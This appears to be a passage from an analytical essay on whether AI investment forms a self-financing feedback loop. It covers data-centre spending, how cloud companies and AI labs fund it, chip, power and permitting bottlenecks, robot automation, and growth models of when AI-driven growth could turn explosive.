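AI earnings cover only a small part of what companies now spend on data centres. Most of the money still comes from older businesses, such as online advertising and office software, and a growing share comes from lenders and shareholders. The feedback loop therefore runs much faster than AI earnings alone would allow, and it would slow if investors lost confidence.

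### A simple model of the loop

Over a year, the dollar value of the stock of AI chips grows at this rate:

growth = *s* × *m* − *d* + *x*

- *m* is the operating surplus per dollar of chips: what customers pay for the AI work, minus electricity, staff and other running costs.
- *s* is the share of that surplus that the owners spend on new chips.
- *d* is depreciation, the share of their value that the chips lose in a year.
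- *x* is money from outside the loop, per dollar of chips. It includes loans and share sales, and also profits from businesses that have little to do with AI.

Suppose $100 billion of chips earn a surplus of $40 billion a year (*m* = 0.4), the owners spend all of it on more chips (*s* = 1), and the chips lose a fifth of their value each year (*d* = 0.2). The stock then grows by 20% a year without outside money and doubles in just under four years. If investors add $50 billion in the first year (*x* = 0.5), growth that year is 70%. To keep growth at 70%, they would have to add 70% more money each year than the year before.

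Depreciation is partly a guess about how long chips will be worth running. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives its servers and network equipment a useful life of six years, which makes *d* about 17% a year. If better chips made the old ones worthless after three years, *d* would be 33%, and growth in the example would drop to about 7%.

The surplus *m* falls if AI workers multiply faster than demand for their work. Suppose each dollar of chips brings in 50 cents a year and costs 10 cents to run. The number of AI workers then doubles, and operators cut prices until customers buy all the extra work:

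| Demand | Price of AI work | *m* | Growth without outside money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles at the old price | No change | 0.40 | +20% |
| Unchanged, price elasticity of 4 | −16% | 0.32 | +12% |
| Unchanged, price elasticity of 2 | −29% | 0.25 | +5% |
| Unchanged, price elasticity of 1 | −50% | 0.15 | −5% |

Demand for AI work has to grow faster than spending on chips, because each new generation of chips and software does more work per dollar.

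### What AI companies earn

The research firm TrendForce expects capital expenditure by nine large cloud companies in the United States and China to reach $957 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 total, and to exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion.

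The table shows what the main sellers of AI and cloud computing earned in that quarter. OpenAI's results come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and Anthropic's from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The cloud figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese article on the technology companies' results.

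| | Revenue | Compared with a year earlier | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | About 12 times as much | −$0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Almost 3 times as much | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Amazon's cloud business, AWS | $46.0 billion | +39% | +$17.8 billion |
| Microsoft's Azure | $33.2 billion | +48% | Not reported separately |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | +103% | +$11.1 billion |

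OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion, or 13% of what the four big companies spent. This figure understates AI revenue, since Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI work. But adding all cloud revenue would overstate it, because cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and web hosting, as well as the rent that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their chips. Some of Google Cloud's growth also came from selling its TPU chips to other companies, and each sale brings in money once, however much work the chip later does.

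Cloud revenue is still useful as an upper limit on AI earnings. AWS took in $46 billion and spent $51.1 billion on capital expenditure, so its revenue couldn't have covered its new equipment even if running the business had cost nothing.

Revenue can also grow quickly without producing a surplus. OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, while its costs (roughly revenue plus adjusted loss) rose from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra costs. Some of those costs were for research on future models, so serving the new customers may well have been profitable by itself.

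Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed its loss to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion, even after paying for its research. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter.

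Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through partners. If a partner kept 20% of a $100 sale, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI might report $80.

### Who pays for the rest?

Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure. In the third quarter it was about −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft. Together, the four companies were about $26 billion short, so their operations paid for at most 88% of their $210 billion in capital expenditure. Some of the shortfall was temporary. Alphabet, for example, paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell.

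Much of the 88% came from shopping, advertising and software businesses that these companies ran long before the AI boom. Meta is the clearest case, because it earns its money from advertising. AI helps it choose which adverts to show, so some of its ad revenue is a return on AI. But Meta's quarterly revenue rose by about $13 billion from a year earlier, while its capital expenditure rose by about $15.5 billion. Even if AI had caused all the revenue growth, and the extra sales had cost nothing, that growth would not have covered the extra spending. Meta also told investors that Muse, its AI agent, takes a lot of compute to run and should become profitable only after large efficiency gains.

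These older businesses are growing too slowly to keep up with capital spending. Epoch AI finds that the five largest US cloud companies' operating cash flow has grown by about 23% a year and their capital expenditure by about 70%. On those trends, Alphabet's spending would have overtaken its cash flow in early 2027 and Meta's in late 2027, but this happened sooner at both companies. The companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its useful life, even though they pay for it upfront.

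The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest cloud companies to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 (*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, 2026). Channelwise adds that S&P doesn't project a recovery until 2029. I wouldn't put much weight on that date. In December 2025, Fortune reported a Bank of America forecast that the cloud companies' capital expenditure would reach $632 billion by 2029, but four of them now plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

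Borrowing fills a growing part of the gap. FactSet (2026) calculates that new debt at five of these companies rose from 9% of capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the year to mid-2026. Alphabet also sold $84.75 billion of new shares in June. The AI laboratories depend on investors too. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, nearly five times its third-quarter revenue, when it listed its shares in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and has completed an initial $11 billion of the round (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

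Companies have also promised to spend money that they don't yet have. Anthropic has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, but the commitments run over roughly two decades, so the company can meet them if it keeps growing. Alphabet has future purchase commitments of $924 billion. The cloud companies treat contracts like Anthropic's as evidence of future demand, but the laboratories' ability to pay depends on their future sales and on raising more money.

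### Is the borrowing dangerous?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warned that the financing of AI is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank estimates that the largest technology companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. The Bank thinks these commitments could become harder to meet if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

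Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends the money renting that company's chips. The cloud company then reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid for any AI work. This money belongs under *x* in the equation, even though it looks like a higher *m*.

Opaque financing often involves a separate company that borrows to build a data centre and then leases it to a technology company. Meta, for instance, owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion. It will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029, but much of the cost may never appear in its capital expenditure.

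*An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US think tank, finds little sign of financial fragility that would matter for the whole economy. Its main evidence is that US companies were still paying for most of their investment out of profits. It contrasts the 2001 crash, when internet companies had raised money mainly by selling shares and the losses fell mostly on their shareholders, with 2008, when lenders had borrowed heavily against houses and losses spread from one institution to the next. EPI estimates that a $10 trillion fall in share prices would cut US consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP, which would hurt but probably wouldn't cause a recession in an otherwise healthy economy.

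EPI's data stop at the end of 2025, before free cash flow turned negative at three of the four big companies, so I think the Bank of England has the better account of late 2026. The argument about shares still has some merit. Alphabet's and Anthropic's share sales raised $166 billion, more than half the amount raised by the year's AI bonds. Nasdaq companies also lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, and the Bank found little effect on other markets. However, that fall in share prices did not test how other markets would react if a large borrower failed to pay.

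### How much compute does paid work?

Chips used for research and training bring in no revenue this year, so they lower *m*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development in 2025, after using a larger share for research in 2024. Anthropic devoted only about a fifth of its compute spending to inference in the first half of 2026.

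Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Applying the two shares to those figures implies that fewer than 40% of the two companies' chips were serving users, and many of ChatGPT's users don't pay. The calculation is rough because it combines figures from two different years and uses Anthropic's spending as a measure of its chip use.

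Five leading laboratories (the other three belong to Google, Meta and SpaceX) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. Other companies rent much of the rest, or use it for products such as advertising. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that these estimates are uncertain because developers rarely say which chips they use, so researchers have to infer the numbers from electricity use and spending. Google DeepMind's figure, for example, could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

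The loop depends heavily on how chips are split between paid work and research. Suppose chips that do paid work earn a surplus of 80 cents per dollar, and research chips earn nothing. If half the chips do paid work, *m* is 0.4. If only a fifth do, *m* is 0.16, which is less than a depreciation rate of 0.2, so the stock of chips would shrink without outside money.

A laboratory could raise *m* almost immediately by moving chips from research to customers, if customers wanted the extra work, but it would probably lose many of them once a rival released a better model. OpenAI is instead increasing its spending on compute. It has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, while its revenue for the year would be only about $37 billion even if fourth-quarter revenue reached $15 billion.

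### Will customers want all this compute?

If demand grows quickly enough, today's outside money is an ordinary investment that future earnings will repay. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Supply was probably still ahead. Epoch AI put demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, and the capacity of Nvidia's newest chips at 500 million to 20 billion. If supply were 6 billion and demand 1 billion, demand would catch up in about 20 months at those growth rates.

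Events since then suggest that compute is scarce. Anthropic paid far more than usual to get chips at short notice, and Microsoft spent less than planned because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. But a shortage of chips doesn't necessarily mean that customer demand is high, because AI laboratories also rent chips for research, partly with investors' money.

Token counts can also mislead. Google's count probably includes the free summaries in its search results. Even where customers pay, tokens grow faster than revenue. Over the past year, the number of tokens on Amazon's Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models, grew nearly 17-fold, while spending by its largest customers grew nearly sevenfold. If those customers are typical, revenue per token fell by more than half. The tenfold growth in Epoch AI's figures also happened while prices were falling, so it partly reflects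 customers buying more because tokens got cheaper. Growth in demand at a fixed price, which keeps *m* from falling, must have been slower.

Companies can also misjudge their own sales. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Sales forecasts change faster than companies can build data centres, so an error like that can leave a company paying for chips it doesn't need.

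Overbuilding would hurt investors more than customers. The owner of an idle chip earns something by running it whenever the price of AI work exceeds the cost of electricity and other operating expenses, even if that price will never repay the cost of the chip. A glut would therefore make AI workers cheap and plentiful for a few years. Companies would stop buying new chips, and the loop would stall until demand caught up or the old chips wore out. EPI also says that AI could raise productivity a lot and still fail to produce the profits that investors expect.

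### How far does the loop finance itself?

AWS and Google Cloud made operating profits of 36% to 39% of revenue. If Azure made 40%, and depreciation at all three was 25% of revenue, the three cloud businesses together produced about $70 billion of cash in the quarter, a third of what the four big companies spent. Treating all of that cash as AI earnings is generous, because it includes money from ordinary cloud customers and rent that OpenAI could pay only because investors covered its losses, though it leaves out AI's contribution to advertising. I guess that AI's own earnings pay for between a tenth and a quarter of the new data centres.

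This guess gives a rough idea of how fast the loop would run without outside money. Suppose the four companies' equipment is now worth $1.2 trillion, out of the more than $2 trillion they have ever spent on capital expenditure, and loses 14% of its value a year, since buildings last longer than chips. At the third-quarter rate of spending, $840 billion a year, the value of the equipment is growing by about 56% a year. If AI's own earnings had to pay for everything, the value would do something between shrink by 7% and grow by 4% a year.

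The self-financed share should rise because AI revenue is growing faster than capital expenditure. The next table shows how long OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would take to match the four companies' spending if that spending grew by 60% a year, the rate TrendForce forecasts for 2027.

| Growth in the two companies' revenue | Time to match capital expenditure |
| --- | --- |
| 4.7-fold a year (Anthropic's latest quarterly rate) | About 2 years |
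| 3-fold a year (OpenAI's growth over the past year) | About 3 years |
| 2-fold a year | About 9 years |

Anthropic's quarterly growth has slowed from 144% to 47%, so the first row is probably too optimistic. The two companies' revenue would also need to exceed the spending, because it has to cover their staff and running costs too. If their revenue grew by less than 60% a year, it would never catch up with the spending unless the cloud companies slowed their building.

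## What limits how fast data centres can be built?

A company can put up a data centre's building in a year or two, but a new chip factory takes about five years, and some electrical equipment also takes longer than the building does. Whichever of these is scarcest limits how fast the feedback loop can run. People still do much of the physical work, so AI workers can't yet build more AI workers by themselves.

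Developers usually seek permits, order power equipment and reserve chips at the same time, so the slowest step determines when a data centre opens. The waiting times below for transformers, turbines and grid connections are rough figures from 2025.

| Stage | Typical wait | Supply in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-bandwidth memory | Several years for a new factory | Short, perhaps until 2030 |
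| Processor chips | About three months from an existing factory, or five years for a new one | Short, perhaps until 2028 |
| Packaging (joining processors to memory) | Depends mostly on the supply of processors | Tight but easing |
| Large transformers | Two to four years | Short |
| Large gas turbines | Three to seven years | Short |
| Grid connection | Several years in the busiest areas | Long queues |
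| Construction | Six months at best, usually one to two years | Some labour problems and late suppliers |
| Permits | Varies by place | New York has paused large projects, and other states may follow |

### Memory and processors

High-bandwidth memory is expensive to make because manufacturers stack many layers of memory into one chip. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that making it takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio is heading towards four. They wrote the article for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip and data-centre industries.

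*2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers had largely finished dividing up their 2027 capacity among buyers by August. The chief executive of SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). The company thinks the shortage could last through 2030. It benefits when customers believe this, because worried customers sign longer contracts at higher prices.

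SK Hynix has the money to expand. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of $62 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, so one quarter's profit could pay for three or four. Yet the company plans to spend only about $30 billion or a little more on capacity in the whole year.

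Part of the explanation is that memory makers have lost money in past gluts. IDC (2026), a market research firm, thinks they are deliberately holding back supply and letting prices rise. Their caution is understandable, since SK Hynix's shares have fallen by about half from their mid-year peak on fears that AI spending will slow. Customers can take over some of this risk by promising to buy for several years, and SK Hynix has signed such agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Micron, another memory maker, is spending $50 billion on an expansion in Idaho that includes two factories. The first should start producing in mid-2027, according to Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage*.

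The supply of processors is also limited. Most leading AI chips now use the same family of manufacturing processes at the Taiwanese company TSMC, which lacks the cleanroom space to install more machines. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that TSMC would be unable to fully meet demand for two years. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, a chip factory takes five years to go from planning to volume production, so a factory planned now will probably add nothing to supply before the early 2030s.

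In the meantime, AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes chips. If TSMC gave AI a quarter of the wafers that phones use in this process family in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. But there will be less capacity left to redirect in 2027, when Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of the output, up from just under 60% in 2026. Giving AI the remaining 14% would increase its supply by only about a sixth.

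Memory makers could also switch capacity from consumer products to high-bandwidth memory. If sales of those products fell by 25%, the ordinary memory freed up would equal nearly 80% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory, measured in bits. But each bit of high-bandwidth memory takes three times as much capacity to make, so the freed capacity would meet only about a quarter of that demand.

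### Electricity and builders

A data centre needs transformers to lower the grid's voltage to a level its equipment can use. In 2025, buyers often waited more than two years for a large transformer. Developers can avoid the grid connection by generating power on site, but many want the same gas turbines as electricity companies, and the few manufacturers of large turbines have long backlogs. Smaller generators are easier to get but usually cost more to run.

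The US government treats the shortage of grid equipment as a national problem. According to Citrini Research, the president authorised support for making this equipment under the Defense Production Act in April 2026. This may help manufacturers pay for new factories, but a transformer factory takes years to build and staff.

Construction workers are easier to move than factories. A developer that pays more can hire electricians from other building sites within weeks, although this leaves those sites with fewer. Increasing the total number of electricians takes longer, since an American apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), also written for SemiAnalysis, is optimistic about how much builders will finish, but acknowledges that they complain about absent workers and late suppliers.

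### Local opposition

In July 2026, New York became the first US state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. The moratorium pauses new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on electricity, water and air, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Projects together seeking more than 12 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections in the state. That figure also includes other heavy users of electricity, and developers often apply for more power than they use. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

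Most restrictions are local. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that in most states at least one city or county had moved to pause construction. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. It also reports that Vivek Ramaswamy, then the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, called for a moratorium until the state passed new rules.

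The November elections made more state pauses likely. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) bases its figure on a project tracker that Thomas's company sells, and *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) gives a similar figure. The 41% is close to a worst case because it assumes that every governor who could pause construction will. If the governors paused half of these projects for a year and none moved elsewhere, about 20% of planned US capacity would be a year late. Thomas expects pauses in some of the largest markets but does not expect the boom to end.

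Opposition stalled $130 billion of US data centre projects in a single quarter, according to Zafar (2026), *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*. Five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centres in 2026, according to PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*. If the stalled projects would have taken three years to build, losing all of them would cut annual spending by about $43 billion, or 6% of the five companies' total. If as much stalled every quarter for a year and none of it resumed or moved, the cut would reach about 25%. Opposition could therefore slow the whole industry if it kept blocking projects, although blocking a few would have little effect.

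### How much capacity will open in 2027?

SemiAnalysis forecast in October 2026 that 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity would open in 2027. This is about 26 times the power that OpenAI's compute drew in 2025, and roughly as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter had called SemiAnalysis's previous forecast of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and expected about 25 gigawatts.

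Ontiveros and colleagues point to 40 sites, with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts, that are due to open in 2027. Most are more than half finished and already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. These sites alone would nearly reach Gerstner's total of 25 gigawatts, and hundreds of others are well advanced, so the total would be that low only if delays were widespread.

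SemiAnalysis's forecast, however, leaves little room for delays. The company counts 60 gigawatts under construction, and about five-sixths of that would have to open in 2027 for its forecast to be right, unless developers also start and finish other projects within the year. If nine-tenths of the capacity at the 40 sites and half of the rest opened on time, the total would be about 40 gigawatts. A total between the two forecasts seems more likely than either.

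SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to present its data as better than what it calls Gerstner's "hunch". But it has also predicted delays at individual sites, including an Oracle project in New Mexico, and its customers can check the forecasts against what opens. SemiAnalysis also cites the almost $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases that tenants have signed in 2026. These leases show demand for the buildings, but are weak evidence that developers can find the workers and equipment to finish them.

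A finished data centre also needs chips. Microsoft recently spent less than planned because data-centre capacity arrived late, but SemiAnalysis thinks memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If there are only enough chips to fill 35 gigawatts of data centres, opening 50 gigawatts would add no more AI workers than opening 35.

### What can money speed up?

Within a year, existing supplies mostly go to the companies that pay the most. An AI company can outbid a phone maker for wafers, pay electricians to leave other sites, or rent generators until a grid connection is ready. It can also pay outside firms to package its chips, which is one reason packaging has become less of a constraint. These options speed up AI data centres partly by slowing other industries, and they become more expensive as AI's share of each supply grows.

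Within about five years, money can increase supply by paying for memory factories, transformer plants and training for electricians, if the companies involved expect demand to last. New processor factories take close to the full five years. AI revenue earned in 2026 can therefore buy a larger share of today's chips, but it will have little effect on the total number of chips until around 2030.

Developers can't guarantee public consent by spending more. Paying for grid upgrades, as New York now wants them to, may win over people who mainly worry about their electricity bills. It is less likely to persuade farmers who fear for their land and water, and it would not stop voters from electing a governor who promised a moratorium. Spending more can also do little to shorten the time it takes to make a chip, which is about three months even in a working factory.

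### Why the loop still needs people

AI can help with the parts of this work that happen on a computer, such as chip design, engineering drawings and permit applications. People still pull the cables, connect the cooling pipes, install the turbines and repair the machines in chip factories. Suppose a data centre takes six months of design and paperwork, then 18 months of building. Even if AI did the design and paperwork instantly, it would shorten the project by only a quarter.

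The feedback loop is therefore only partly closed. More AI workers can earn more money and design better data centres, but they don't increase the number of electricians. To close the loop fully, robots would also have to do the physical work, including mining metals, making components and repairing other robots.

Robots wouldn't have to do all the construction work to make a large difference. If they did 90% of the hours of work on each site, the same number of people could build ten times as many data centres. The number of people would then limit further growth, unless robots could also do the remaining 10%.

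The cost of robots is unlikely to be the main obstacle once they can do the work. *The AI industrial explosion* (2026) assumes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and works almost non-stop. At $30 an hour, its work would be worth about $260,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. These assumptions are generous, since humanoid robots now cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But even a $100,000 robot working at a quarter of a person's speed would pay for itself in about 18 months. The harder problem is making a robot that can wire an unfamiliar building without constant help.

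Experts disagree about when that will happen. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. His main reason is that practical obstacles in the physical world have repeatedly made robots take longer than people expected.

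### Measuring whether capital reproduces itself

Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, discusses how to tell whether machines are starting to reproduce without human labour in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, an interview by the research group Forethought. Trammell and colleagues track one such measure in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. It asks how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately goes to owners of capital, all the way down the supply chain:

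capital's share of a product = share paid to capital by its maker + sum of (share spent on each input × capital's share of that input)

Suppose a company sells a server for $100. It pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 as a return on its capital and spends $50 on parts. If 40% of the money spent on parts ultimately goes to capital, capital receives $30 + 0.4 × $50 = $50, or 50% of the server's price. A share of 100% would mean that no one anywhere in the supply chain earned wages, so machines could make more machines without people.

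As of July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any sector was also flat and below its peak from earlier this century. By this measure, the feedback loop is not closing yet.

Capital's share of costs can be a misleading measure of automation when supplies are short. The memory maker SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80% of its revenue in the third quarter, so high memory prices could raise capital's share of a server's cost even if robots replaced no workers. A shortage of electricians could raise wages and so lower capital's share, even while robots took over some of the wiring. A rise in capital's share would be stronger evidence of automation if the hours of human work needed for each chip or building also fell.

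### How fast could machines build machines?

*The AI industrial explosion* estimates how quickly factories, mines and power plants could multiply if machines did all the work. It uses US government data on what 398 industries buy from each other and how much equipment they need. For each industry, the basic equation is:

output = materials + replacement of worn-out equipment + *g* × equipment in use

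Here *g* is the growth rate. If a dollar of output takes 50 cents of materials and 10 cents for replacing worn-out equipment, 40 cents is left for new equipment. If making that dollar of output requires 60 cents' worth of equipment, *g* is 0.4/0.6, or 67% a year, and the stock of equipment doubles in about a year. The full model adds the robots and computers that replace people, then finds the mix of industries that makes *g* as large as possible.

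| How hard factories run | Doubling time if all output builds more capital | Doubling time if people consume part of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in a national emergency | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | 9 months | 1.2 years |

The result doesn't depend much on cheap robots. The model still gives a doubling time of just over two years when robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories run as they do today, before allowing for construction delays and harder mining. Metals also slow growth only a little. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's capital with current methods would use up most of the reserves, so the economy would need to switch to other energy sources. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* likewise argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

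These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. The US economy has too many services and too little heavy industry, and the series estimates that changing the mix would take several years even after full automation.

Chip factories are the weakest point in the argument. The model uses an average delay of six months for buildings, equivalent to about a year of construction, but a chip factory takes around five years from planning to volume production. When a reader raised this, the author replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's equipment, and that firms could make up for long delays by building more factories at once.

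If chip production doubled every 1.2 years and each factory took five years to plan and build, the factories in planning or under construction would need about 17 times the capacity of all existing ones. Robots might shorten the five years, and better chip designs would reduce the number of factories needed. But if firms had only enough factories under way to match existing capacity, chip production would double once every five years, no matter how fast the rest of the economy could grow.

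## Would the loop speed up economic growth?

More chips and data centres raise output, but they don't automatically make its growth keep accelerating. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because the number of workers who can use the machines hardly changes. Automation weakens this effect, and AI that also does research could outweigh it. Some growth models then predict explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising until output would become infinite at a finite date. Other, similar models predict that growth will pick up only slowly over several decades. The two groups of models differ mostly in how much the tasks that still need humans limit the rest of the economy.

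### Why extra machines add less and less

Suppose an economy uses $250 worth of capital (machines and buildings) to produce $100 a year. It invests 20% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. It adds $20 of capital and loses $12.50, so its capital grows by 3% a year.

If machines do a third of the work by value and the number of workers stays the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). Investment rises to about $25 a year, but $25 worth of the larger capital stock now wears out each year, so growth stops. Real economies have kept growing because technology improved and the workforce expanded.

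The brake gets weaker as machines take over more of the work:

| Share of work that machines do | Output after capital doubles | Growth of capital after it doubles (3% at first) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third | +26% | About 0 |
| Half | +41% | 0.7% |
| Nine tenths | +87% | 2.5% |
| All | +100% | 3% |

When machines do everything, growth stops slowing down and stays at a constant rate that depends on how much each dollar of machines produces. That rate could be very high, since an economy of self-reproducing machines might double in size every year or two. Restrepo similarly finds that output ends up growing in line with compute. But investment alone can't keep raising the growth rate. The machines also have to keep getting better, which takes research.

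### When does growth become explosive?

Davidson and colleagues combine the investment loop and the research loop in one condition. In their model, growth is explosive if:

*f*Y + *f*S + 5*f*H + 0.53*f*A > 1

Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy: production (*f*Y), software research (*f*S), hardware research (*f*H) and all other research (*f*A). To see where the condition comes from, suppose the economy gets 1% more AI labour. This has four effects:

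- Output rises by *f*Y%. If investors keep spending the same share of output on chips, they also buy *f*Y% more chips.
- Software research effort rises by *f*S%, and AI software eventually becomes *f*S% more efficient, so the same chips can run that many more AI workers.
- Hardware research effort rises by *f*H%. Each 1% of extra effort eventually provides 5% more computation per dollar.
- Other research raises productivity across the economy. This adds 0.53*f*A% to output, and so to purchases of chips.

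Each effect leads to more AI labour. If they add up to more than 1%, every round of the loop produces a bigger percentage increase than the one before, and the growth rate keeps rising. If they add up to less than 1%, each increase is smaller and the loop fades.

The multipliers 1, 5 and 0.53 measure the returns to research and already allow for new ideas getting harder to find. A multiplier of 5 would fit an industry in which research effort grew by 7% a year and computation per dollar grew by 35% a year.

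If AI does no research, only *f*Y is left, and it can't be more than 1. The investment loop alone can therefore reach the threshold but never cross it, as in the last row of the table above. With research included, fairly small shares are enough:

| What AI does | Sum | Time until the singularity in the simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13% of tasks everywhere | About 1 | At the threshold |
| 20% of hardware research and nothing else | 1 | At the threshold |
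| 15% of tasks everywhere | 1.13 | 16 years |
| 20% of tasks everywhere | 1.51 | 9 years |
| All software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 years |

The singularity here is the date when output becomes infinite in the model. Real output would reach physical limits first, so these dates are best read as a measure of how quickly growth could take off.

The sum determines whether growth explodes, but not how soon. Automating all software research has a lower sum than automating 20% of tasks everywhere, but it leads to a singularity sooner. This is probably because AI software is already improving quickly, and a better program can run on existing chips as soon as it is ready.

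Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, which gives a rough idea of how close the leading companies are to the threshold. If *f*S were 0.26 for the whole industry, AI would also have to do about 11% of the tasks in the other three areas to reach it. But Claude did this research under human supervision, and most of the industry is probably behind Anthropic.

### How much do the results depend on chips?

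The multiplier of 5 for hardware research matters more than any other number in the condition. Chip makers achieved most of their past progress by shrinking transistors, which gets harder as the parts approach the size of atoms. If the multiplier were 2 in future, two of the scenarios would fall well short of the threshold:

| What AI does | Sum if the hardware multiplier is 5 | Sum if it is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
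| 13% of tasks everywhere | About 1 | 0.6 |
| 20% of hardware research and nothing else | 1 | 0.4 |
| All software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere | 1.33 | 1.18 |

The third scenario holds up because it relies on software research instead. But if 1% more effort improved AI software by only 0.6%, the scenario's sum would be 0.93, even with the original hardware multiplier. The effect of extra effort on software is also uncertain, because researchers have a much shorter record for AI software than for chips.

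Hardware research also takes time to have an effect, because a new kind of chip may need a new factory, and the condition doesn't include this delay. Such delays don't change whether the sum is above 1, but they could make a six-year scenario much longer.

### Would people invest enough?

The condition takes for granted that investment keeps up with output. The share of output that people invest doesn't affect whether growth explodes, as long as it stays constant, but it has a large effect on the timing. The example economy needs $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. For its capital to grow by 30% a year, it would have to invest:

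(30% growth + 5% wear) × 2.5 = 87.5% of output

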